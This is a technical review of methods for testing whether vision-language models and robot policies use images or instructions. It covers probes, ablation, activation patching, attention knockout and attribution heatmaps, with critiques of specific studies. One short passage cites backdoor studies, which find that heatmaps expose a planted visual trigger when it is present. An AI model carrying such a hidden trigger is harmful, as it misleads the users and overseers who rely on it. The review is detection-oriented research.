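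These labels are weak evidence of whether the model used the image. Burgess and colleagues argue that a model may still use the image on a question it could have guessed. The "non-mirage-like" label depends only on whether the model detected that the image was missing, and a model that detects this might still answer from its language prior when an image is present. The researchers also tried two other labelling schemes but rejected them because they lowered the classifiers' accuracy. This criterion favours labels that are easy to predict over labels that are correct. A more direct way to assign labels would be to edit the image so that the correct answer changes, then check whether the model's answer changes with it.

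To reduce differences in topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They chose pairs with the same image in which one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another did not. They averaged the activations over the words of the response or over the image tokens, and trained linear probes on these pairs. They tested the probes on balanced sets, where chance is 50%. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on the text of the responses.

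| Model and method | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, text of the response | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Ovis, linear probe | 75% | 65% | 68% |
| Ovis, linear probe on differences | 97% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen, text of the response | 59% | 55% | 45% |
| Qwen, linear probe | 72% | 58% | 57% |
| Qwen, linear probe on differences | 96% | 79% | 76% |

The ordinary linear probes give modest evidence that the activations carry information about the labels beyond the wording of the response. The evidence is strongest on VQA-RAD, where the probes beat the text classifier by 13 points for both models. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, they beat it by only 1 point, with just 18 training samples. When the researchers used all the labelled answers instead of matched pairs, the text classifier scored 73–82% on Qwen's responses, compared with 59–65% for the linear probes. The matched pairs were therefore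 necessary, because wording was an easy shortcut in the unmatched data.

The linear probes on differences are not comparable with the ordinary ones. For each question, they receive

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{with image}}-h_{\text{without image}}$$

This method combines two runs of the model, one with the image and one without, while an ordinary linear probe receives only the run with the image. The labels depend on what the model does without the image, so the second run gives the probe information about how the researchers assigned them. For instance, if that run's activations reflect a refusal to answer, the probe can identify a "non-mirage-like" case without any evidence about how the model used the image. Scores of 96–97% therefore do not show that the run with the image encodes the distinction so clearly. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest using these probes to detect mirage-like answers, but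 anyone who has run the model with and without the image can apply the labelling rules directly.

The researchers also propose two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and another in which it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the linear probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the text gives fewer clues. They measured those clues by how much the question raised the log-probability Ovis gave the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". On average the question raised it by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but lowered it by 0.41 on VQA-RAD.

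This pattern fits two mechanisms, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and answer format. A closer test within MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA did not support the idea. The researchers trained linear probes separately on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that did not, and accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. They attribute this to a difference between what people and models can answer without an image. They present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require interventions such as steering or activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

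## Disabling parts of the network

Internal ablation can test whether a model uses the information that a linear probe recovers. Researchers can replace a component's output, block the connections between tokens or copy activations from one run into another.

### Replacing a component's output

The component can be as large as a layer or as small as a neuron. Many studies ablate attention heads, the units within a layer that let each token collect information from other tokens. The researcher records the intact model's score on a set of questions, then measures the score again with the chosen component's output replaced for every question. Three kinds of replacement are common.

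| Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output | The component may never produce a zero |
| The mean output over many inputs | Whatever varies between inputs | The mean may not match any real input |
| The output on another input (resampling) | Whatever differs between the two inputs | It brings in the other input's content |

Suppose a head's output is 6 when a picture contains grass and 4 when it doesn't. Setting the output to 5 removes the information about grass. Setting it to 0 also removes a constant that later layers may depend on, so a drop in accuracy would be weak evidence that the model relies on grass. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally recommend replacing activations with those from another input, because the researcher can then change one property and hold the others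 fixed.

### Blocking attention between tokens

Attention knockout blocks a connection between tokens and leaves the components in place. An attention head computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V$$

*Q* and *K* determine how much weight each token gives to every other token, *V* holds the information that passes between them, and *d* is the length of the vectors in *Q* and *K*. The researcher adds the mask *M*, in which an entry of 0 changes nothing and an entry of −∞ sets the corresponding weight to zero, so that no information passes directly from one token to the other. The remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1.

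If a researcher blocks the answer token's attention to the image tokens, the image can still affect the answer indirectly, through question tokens that attended to the image in an earlier layer.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching uses two inputs that lead to different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

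1. Run the model on a clean input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one activation with the saved one.

The score *s* can be the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". The share of the difference that the patch restores is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

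If the clean, corrupted and patched runs score 3, −1 and 2, the recovery is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the same formula to prompts that ask how many times a letter occurs in a word. The recoveries of different components need not add up to 1, because a late component may pass on the same information as an earlier one.

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original to keep its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can give different results. Suppose an answer depends on components A and B, and the researcher patches only A:

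| What the answer requires | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either A or B | Restores the answer | No effect |

### The corrupted input decides what the researcher finds

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching finds components that handle the landmark if the corrupted prompt names the Louvre instead, and components that handle the language if the corrupted prompt is the same sentence in Italian. Neither comparison finds components that respond in the same way to the original and corrupted prompts.

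A researcher therefore needs a behavioural contrast before patching, meaning a change of input that changes the output. The recovery formula divides by the size of the change in output. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the scene's usual task whichever object the instruction named. If a researcher patched between two instructions that name different objects, the denominator would be close to zero, and a small fluctuation could look like full recovery.

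Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared five ways of corrupting an instruction. They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO-10, the suite of longer tasks also known as LIBERO-Long. In both policies, a separate module turns the VLM's activations into movements, and the researchers patched the layers of that module. They scored the results by the error between the predicted and recorded movements.

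| Corrupted instruction | Correct movement | What a large effect points to |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym | Unchanged | Sensitivity to wording |
| A more abstract word, such as "fruit" for "apple" | Unchanged if only one object fits | Use of the specific word |
| The opposite direction, such as "right" for "left" | Different | Use of direction words |
| An object absent from the scene | None | Use of the object's name |
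| An empty instruction | Unspecified | Use of any part of the instruction, or a reaction to its absence |

Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both policies. In GR00T, the other changes had almost identical effects in layers 1 to 7 and differed mainly in layers 9 to 17. Empty instructions had the strongest effect in the late layers. Testing only empty instructions would not have revealed the strong effect of reversed directions in the early layers. Naming an absent object had about the same effect on GR00T as using a synonym, which suggests that the policy made little use of the object's identity in these scenes.

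Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, even when the new instruction called for a different movement. A policy that correctly moved right when told to would therefore have a large error. They note that their results show where language influences the movement, but not whether the policy interprets it correctly.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Activation patching needs a new run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Despite its name, it scores activations, not pixels or words. For an activation *a*, the estimate is

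$$(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})^{\top}\,\nabla_a s$$

The gradient ∇*s*, measured on the corrupted run, gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. If one number differs by 2 between the runs and the score rises by 0.3 per unit, that number's estimated contribution is 0.6. The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant over the whole difference.

That assumption held for one of the two robot policies. The correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the study's gradient formula predicted that restoring the clean activation would increase the error, but actually restoring it reduced the error. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097. Attribution patching can suggest which layers to examine, but researchers have to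 check its estimates with activation patching in each model.

### Two routes from the instruction to the movement

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, used attention knockout on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They blocked connections at two stages: while the model combined the images with the text, and while it generated the movement. They ran 200 episodes per LIBERO suite for each condition. These are the success rates for π0.5:

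| Blocked connection | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Movement to instruction | 86.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Movement to all text tokens | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Movement to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Images to text and text to images | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| The same, and movement to all text tokens | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

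Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on a route from vision to movement, which limits the role of language. The Goal results show that the policy still uses the instruction. Only the instruction identifies the task in that suite, yet blocking the direct connection from movement to instruction did not reduce success, while blocking the exchange between images and text cut success to 11.5%. The instruction therefore seems to reach the movement through the image tokens, so blocking those tokens removes linguistic as well as visual information.

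The last condition blocks every route from the instruction to the movement, so its results should resemble those of a behavioural test with no instruction, and they do. On three suites, the success rates are within 3 points of those Fang and colleagues found for π0.5 without an instruction. On Object, the rate is 11 points lower.

The results on Long also show how knockout can be misleading. With the exchange between images and text blocked, success was 0%, but it rose to 71.5% when the movement tokens were also blocked from reading the text. This is probably because text tokens processed without the images have activations unlike any in training, which disrupt the movement. If so, the 0% is a product of the intervention and does not measure how much π0.5 normally needs the exchange.

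OpenVLA averaged 70.5% across the suites when intact, 23.4% when its movement tokens had no access to the images, and 0% when they had no access to the text. But OpenVLA processes the images before the text, so its text tokens already contain visual information. The experiment also blocked the whole prompt rather than the instruction alone, so the drop to 0% does not show how much OpenVLA relies on the instruction.

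As a control, Shi and colleagues blocked connections they expected to matter little. Blocking the instruction lowered π0.5's performance by an average of 1.3 points, and blocking a line break lowered OpenVLA's by 0.4 points. These controls show that attention knockout does not always cause a collapse, but they are not well matched, because a line break is one token and an image supplies many. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens would be a useful additional control.

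The researchers also blocked attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time to find where in the network a dependence lay. Blocking a single layer may have little effect because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers passed on. On LIBERO-Long, stopping π0.5's movement tokens from attending to the images in the layers around the most vulnerable one cut success to 4%. In OpenVLA, blocking attention around any of several layers reduced success to zero, so its dependence was less concentrated.

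### Tracing a viewpoint shortcut

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) began *When Listening Becomes Easier* with a behavioural test. They trained policies on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, then tested them with the viewpoints swapped. The shortcut rate is the share of these test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the viewpoint instead of the instruction. When the viewpoints differed most, the rate was 99% for π0, 100% for π0.5 and 0% for SmolVLA, a much smaller policy.

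To look for the shortcut inside the network, the researchers averaged the activations of the movement tokens for each training combination of task and viewpoint. For a crossed input with activation *h*, they define the action margin as

$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

Here *c*_task is the average for the combination with the same instruction, and *c*_cue is the average for the combination with the same viewpoint. If *h* is 2 units from the first and 1 unit from the second, and the two averages are 2 units apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means that the activation is closer to the viewpoint's usual task. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, ranking the policies by margin gave much the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate (Kendall correlation 0.83, where 1 is perfect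 agreement).

They then stopped the movement tokens from reading one source of information at a single layer and recorded the change in the margin. In the three policies they report, image information in the early layers generally moved the activations towards the viewpoint's task. In SmolVLA, the instruction moved them back in later layers, but this correction was weak or reversed in the policies prone to the shortcut.

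The behavioural test is strong evidence that π0 and π0.5 followed the viewpoint. The evidence about the layers is less direct, because the knockout experiments measured changes in activations, not in what the robot did. The margin predicts differences between policies, but changing one policy's margin with a knockout may not change how the robot moves. Running the robot with the early image connections blocked would test this, although it could also remove information the robot needs to find the bowl.

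### Does the training support the diagnosis?

Gerigk and colleagues then trained the policies to rely less on the viewpoint. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a classifier that learns to identify the task from the image tokens, while the visual part of the policy learns to make the classifier fail. This makes the image a less consistent indicator of the task, so the policy can use the instruction more easily.

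| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success on crossed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% |
| SmolVLA-V1, with an older VLM | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% |
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% |

These results support the broad claim that the policies identified the task from visual information when they should have used the instruction, but they do not confirm that the shortcut enters in the early layers. The training changes the image tokens before they reach any of those layers, so it could work equally well wherever the policy normally uses the cue.

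SmolVLA improved greatly although it had no measured shortcut. Task scrubbing must therefore have another benefit, perhaps greater tolerance of new combinations of viewpoint and task. This benefit may explain part of the improvement in the other policies. The researchers also chose the training strength using results on crossed inputs, so the reported gains may be too high. One of the three π0.5 training runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%.

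Linear probes could still identify the task from the image tokens after training, so the policies still encoded the cue. The shortcut rate fell because the policies used the cue differently.

A second kind of training casts doubt on the language explanation. Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention from the movement tokens to the image. This raised their measure of the instruction's influence on the activations, relative to the viewpoint's, above 90% in every policy tested. But π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 79%. They conclude that the amount of attention is an incomplete measure of information flow. The result also counts against their measure of influence, which they compute from activations in the first frame, because a policy can score highly on it and still follow the viewpoint.

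### Activations the model never produces

The 0% result for π0.5 on LIBERO-Long illustrates a general problem. Later layers learned to process activations from normal runs, so their response to zero or random values may reveal little about normal behaviour. Blank images cause the same problem in behavioural tests.

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the name of a landmark or person in a prompt: adding random noise to the name's internal representation and replacing the name with a similar one. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as replacement did. In GPT-2 small, noise largely destroyed one attention head's usual attention pattern and made the head appear to harm performance on a task it normally helps with. They recommend replacing the name, because the corrupted prompt is then as normal as the clean one.

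Resampling reduces this problem but does not remove it. An activation copied from another input is normal on its own, but it may conflict with the activations around it. A researcher can repeat the test with several source inputs to check whether the effect depends on one unusual combination.

### Backup components

A component can matter even if removing it has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that take over a task when a researcher disables the head that usually performs it. They cite a study in which this made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 1.0 to the score of the right answer would lower the score by only about 0.3.

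A small drop therefore shows that the component is not necessary, but it is weak evidence that the model does not use the pathway. To find the backup, the researcher can disable several components together, or copy clean activations into a corrupted run one component at a time. Copying activations works when either component alone is enough, as in the table above.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that similar compensation may explain the negative scores in the late layers of their robot policies. By their formula, however, a negative score means that restoring the clean activation reduced the error. Restoring useful information would reduce the error even without compensation, so the scores are not good evidence of it.

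### General damage and sample size

A large drop can also be misleading, because disabling enough of any network makes its answers worse. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) disabled the heads of PaliGemma-3B that attended most to image tokens. They tested the model on captioning and on the question "How many objects are in the image?", and another VLM judged the answers.

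| Heads disabled | Answers judged correct | Captions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 83% |
| 5 | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 72% | 78% |
| 20 | 68% | 66% |

The question scores do not show that disabling these heads reduces accuracy, although the researchers describe the results as causal evidence that it does. The study used 100 to 200 samples. If each condition used a separate set of questions, the standard error of a 4-point difference would be about 6.5 points with 100 questions and 4.6 with 200, so the rise to 72% could easily be chance. The identical scores for 0 and 20 heads are compatible with a true change of up to about 13 points in either direction with 100 questions, or 9 with 200. If every condition used the same questions, counting the answers that became right or wrong would give a more precise comparison.

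The question scores would be hard to interpret even with a larger sample. Disabling visual heads might not affect accuracy much, either because the model can guess a common number of objects without the picture or because backup heads take over from the disabled ones. A blind test, which withholds the image, would show how many of the answers require it.

The 17-point fall in caption accuracy is about three to four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers report no test with other heads, and disabling any 20 heads might make captions worse. The standard control is to disable many random sets of 20 heads from the same layers, one set at a time, and subtract the average drop in accuracy from the original drop. If random sets lowered caption accuracy by 12 points on average, only 5 of the 17 points would be specific to the chosen heads. Testing the model on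 questions without images would also help, because damage limited to vision should not change those answers.

Resampling would make the test more precise. The researcher could replace the heads' outputs with those from a picture containing a different number of objects and keep the question the same. If the model then gave the other picture's number, the heads would carry information that determines the count. General damage could also make the answer wrong, but it would not make that number more likely than any other wrong answer.

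## Attributing an answer to pixels and words

Attribution leaves the network intact and scores each part of the input by its contribution to one output. The result is usually a heatmap, a copy of the picture with the most important regions in bright colours. If the brightest region for the answer "tennis" is the crowd, the researcher has reason to suspect a shortcut.

Every attribution method explains a number, which for an image classifier is the score of the predicted category. A VLM generates its answer one token at a time, so the researcher has to choose a target, such as the log-probability of the word "tennis". *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that both the target and the computational demands of attribution change sharply with such models.

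### The main methods and their formulas

The simplest heatmap uses the gradient, the rate at which the score *s* changes when a pixel changes slightly. It can miss important pixels, because a small change may have no effect when the model is already certain. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline *x*′, often a black picture, to the real picture *x*:

$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial s\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

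The values for all the pixels sum to *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′). If "tennis" scores 0.9 for the photograph and 0.1 for the baseline, the pixel values sum to 0.8. A pixel that matches the baseline always gets a value of zero, so black objects get zero when the baseline is black.

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network, which contains a set of coarse maps *A*^k, each responding to some visual feature. It weights each map by its average gradient and adds them up:

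$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

Here *u* and *v* give the position in the map and *Z* is the number of positions. The maximum removes evidence against the answer.

An attention map needs no gradient. It averages the weights *a* that the answer token gives to image token *j* over *L* layers and *H* heads:

$$m_j=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}a_j^{(l,h)}$$

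Attention maps are easy to extract. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) found in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* that attention-based explanations were the most common kind in studies of multimodal models from 2020 to early 2024. But attention weights are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. They also leave out what later layers do with the information.

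LIME and Shapley values treat the model as a closed box and hide parts of the input. LIME fits a linear formula to the results:

$$\min_{w,b}\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[s(x_z)-b-w\cdot z\big]^2$$

Each *z* is a list with a one for every visible region and a zero for every hidden region, *x*_z is the resulting picture, and *π*(*z*) gives more weight to pictures close to the original. The fitted weight *w*_j is the attribution of region *j*.

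A Shapley value is the average change in the score when part *j* joins a set *S* of visible parts:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[s(S\cup\{j\})-s(S)\big]$$

The fraction weights every order of adding the *n* parts equally. The values sum to the score with everything visible minus the score with everything hidden, and a part that never changes the score gets a value of zero. Because there are 2ⁿ possible sets, researchers estimate the values from a random sample of them. Any bias that the masks introduce affects both methods.

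### Shares for the image and the text

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used Shapley values to measure how far a model depends on each kind of input. They computed a value for every text token and image patch, hiding words with a mask symbol and patches with black. They then added up the absolute values for the text (Φ_T) and the image (Φ_I):

$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I},\qquad \text{V-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_I}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

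They avoided accuracy because a model can use the image and still be wrong. If it misreads the image, its accuracy on that question is zero with or without the image, so a blind test would make the image seem irrelevant.

The study tested six older models. When the models judged whether a caption matched a COCO photograph, the text share was 36% for LXMERT, 50% for CLIP and 63% for a version of ALBEF trained on COCO. On VQA questions, LXMERT's text share was 52%. The balance therefore depended on both the model and the task, whereas earlier studies had found a general preference for one input.

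The text share measures the text's portion of the total contribution, not the size of that total. If text and image each contribute 0.02, the text share is 50%, the same as if each contributed 0.40. One version of ALBEF classified almost every COCO pair as a match, including those with random captions, yet its text share was 63–64%.

A share also doesn't show which cue mattered. In one counting test, LXMERT had to prefer a true caption with a large number to a false one with a small number. Its accuracy was 43%, below chance, compared with 69% on a test with small numbers. This suggests a preference for small numbers, but the text share barely changed, from 47% to 46%. Parcalabescu and Frank regard this stability as a strength, because they wanted a measure independent of correctness. It is a drawback when looking for shortcuts, because the share can stay the same while a shortcut goes from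 helping accuracy to harming it. The values for individual words and patches are more informative, but adding them up discards that detail.

### When the tester does not know the shortcut

To test whether attribution can expose a shortcut, researchers need models whose shortcuts they know. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category.

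They then confirmed the shortcut with a behavioural probe. They added the cue to images that the model did not assign to that category and counted how often the answer changed to the category. They classed a model as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The researchers tested four kinds of heatmap. Besides plain gradients and integrated gradients, they used SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it traces the score back to the pixels. They compared heatmaps with an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

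| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A tester who suspects the tag and has tagged images can see the tag in the heatmap (first row). That finding is less useful because the tag also stood out for models that did not use it (second row). For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the normal model (0.76) than in the shortcut model (0.71).

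Guided backpropagation had the highest score for finding the tag, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because a method that mostly traces sharp edges will highlight a tag whatever the model has learned. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps should change substantially when researchers replace a model's weights with random values, but earlier work cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) found that they do not.

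The third row represents a tester who does not know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give this tester no reliable warning. The two models' maps were similar for guided backpropagation but only weakly similar for the other three methods. The weak similarity shows that the models differed in some way, but two normal models' maps might differ as much, and a tester usually has no second model for comparison. The maps also can't highlight the tag, because it is absent from these images. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the four methods, even for a tester who knew about it.

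Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the tester defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the tester included them as concepts, but a comparison using only medical concepts did not distinguish the models. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction, but they worked only if the tester knew which test image to examine.

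The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. For the shortcut model, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not the participants knew about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

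These models were a small convolutional network and ResNet-50. They classified images and took no text, so the results may not carry over to modern VLMs.

Newer tests with image classifiers give mixed results on whether Grad-CAM can reveal a cue that is absent from the test image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch. Grad-CAM could not explain an error on an image without the patch, but tracing the error to the training images led to sheep with the patch. In the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a toy classifier learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". Grad-CAM's brightest point was in that corner for all the marked images and 92% of the unmarked ones. An empty corner can affect such a model's answer because a missing square is evidence against "automobile",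 but when a cue has no fixed place, its absence gives Grad-CAM no particular location to highlight.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) report that heatmaps highlight a planted visual cue when it is present, and the second also reports that the heatmaps look normal when the cue is absent. No one seems to have run a blinded test like that of Adebayo and colleagues for generative VLMs yet.

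### Heatmaps compared with occlusion

Without a planted cue, researchers can compare a heatmap with the effect of hiding each region. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this for VLMs that read chest X-rays. They covered each of 256 patches with grey, one at a time, recorded the change in the model's preference for its answer, and correlated these changes with six kinds of heatmap.

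For the basic version of Google's MedGemma-4B, the correlation between the attention map and the size of the change was −0.26, and the result for integrated gradients was no better (−0.28). On a second dataset, the correlations between attention and occlusion were about 0.06. The sign therefore depends on the dataset, but neither result is a reason to trust the heatmaps. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14 on the first dataset, but hiding patches hardly affected its answers, and it gave the same answer from the text alone in 99% of cases.

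Occlusion is an imperfect standard, since neighbouring patches may contain the same evidence. The researchers therefore included two ordinary X-ray classifiers as controls and report that both passed. They take this as proof that the failure is specific to the VLMs' heatmaps, but their figures do not support such a sharp contrast. One classifier's heatmap placed 20.9% of its attribution inside the area radiologists had outlined, while the best result for a VLM was 21.4%. The control tests also left out the correlation with occlusion, so it is unclear what a good heatmap would score on that measure.

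### Attention maps and correct answers

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tests the common assumption that a sharp attention map is a sign of a trustworthy answer. It applies a set of measurements called the VLM Reliability Probe to LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

Entropy measures how widely each attention map spreads over the picture, and a count of separate clusters measures how fragmented it is. Over 3,090 answers, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the cluster count (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036).

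Pooling different questions could hide a relationship. In about 22% of LLaVA's correct answers the attention was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. In about 15% of its errors, the attention was tightly focused on the right object. But the shape of the map was equally uninformative within POPE, where every question asks whether an object is present. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance:

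| Signal, on POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Agreement between ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

A neural network trained on LLaVA's complete attention maps reached 0.73, so the maps contain some information about correctness, though not in their sharpness. The linear probes' advantage was largest on POPE. They beat the model's confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons across four benchmarks, and in 4 of 9 without POPE.

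The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible answers, a technique called the logit lens. They tracked the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor. This lead predicted correctness moderately well (0.63–0.72), but calculating it requires knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used to flag likely errors when the model is in use. In LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, most of the lead's growth at the key layer came from the parts that process each token separately, not from attention.

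The shape of attention did not predict correctness, but the patches that received the most attention seemed to matter. Masking the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is causally necessary, but masking changes the image and leaves the attention mechanism in place. They also do not report results for masking the same number of random patches, so some of the drop may come from losing any 30% of the image.

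### Disabling the neurons that predict correctness

Mann and colleagues next disabled individual neurons that their linear probes had used to predict correctness. In LLaVA, disabling the top five lowered accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%, a net loss of four correct answers. Disabling five random neurons did not change accuracy.

Accuracy on questions about identifying objects fell from 100% to 91.7%, which the researchers present as evidence of a fragile bottleneck. The drop could be one error in 12 questions or four in 48, but it cannot be more than four errors unless other answers became correct at the same time. Disabling any one of the five neurons had no measurable effect, but a figure caption in the paper contradicts this by giving an average drop of 30.1% for single neurons.

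The other two models seemed more robust. PaliGemma's accuracy fell 1 point on 100 questions when the researchers disabled 1,000 random neurons, about half of one layer. Qwen2-VL gained 2 points after losing 2,000 neurons, and gained 5 when they bypassed a whole component of the layer. If the questions were mostly yes/no, Qwen2-VL's initial accuracy of 55% was close to chance and had little room to fall. The samples are too small to show that the three designs differ in robustness.

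### Why predicting errors does not detect shortcuts

None of these results measures how well attention maps or linear probes detect shortcuts. A shortcut usually produces right answers on ordinary data, so a good predictor of correctness will rate those answers as likely to be right.

In the leg-counting test by Zhou and colleagues, for example, a perfect predictor of correctness would mark every right answer to a normal picture as correct, but a perfect shortcut detector would flag most of those answers as shortcuts, because the model gave the same answers after the number of legs had changed.

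Therefore, neither the correlation of 0.001 for attention maps nor the score of 0.96 for linear probes shows how well the method reveals shortcuts. To test either method, a researcher would have to use edited images to label each answer by whether it depends on a particular cue, then check whether the method's signal predicts that label.

Attention can also fall on the right object while the model uses the wrong property of it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where attention fell on the correct region but the generated text gave it the wrong attribute. A map that highlights a banana does not show whether the answer "yellow" came from the banana's visible colour or from its shape and the memorised fact that bananas are yellow.

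### Asking the model what it used

A researcher can also ask the model which input determined its answer, and check this verbal attribution with a behavioural probe. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) compared such attributions with the behaviour of ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

Each question in the four tasks had two inputs. In one task, the model had to identify a film's genres from its plot and poster. Two others presented a mathematical problem as both text and a picture, and the fourth split six views from a car's cameras into two sets. The researchers gave the model one input and asked for its answer, a prediction of its answer with both inputs, and a judgement of whether the one input was enough. They then supplied both inputs and compared the new answer with the prediction.

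| Task | Model predicts a different answer | Answer actually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is odd or even | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |

These are medians over the models and the two possible missing inputs. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations, and in the other two they never changed.

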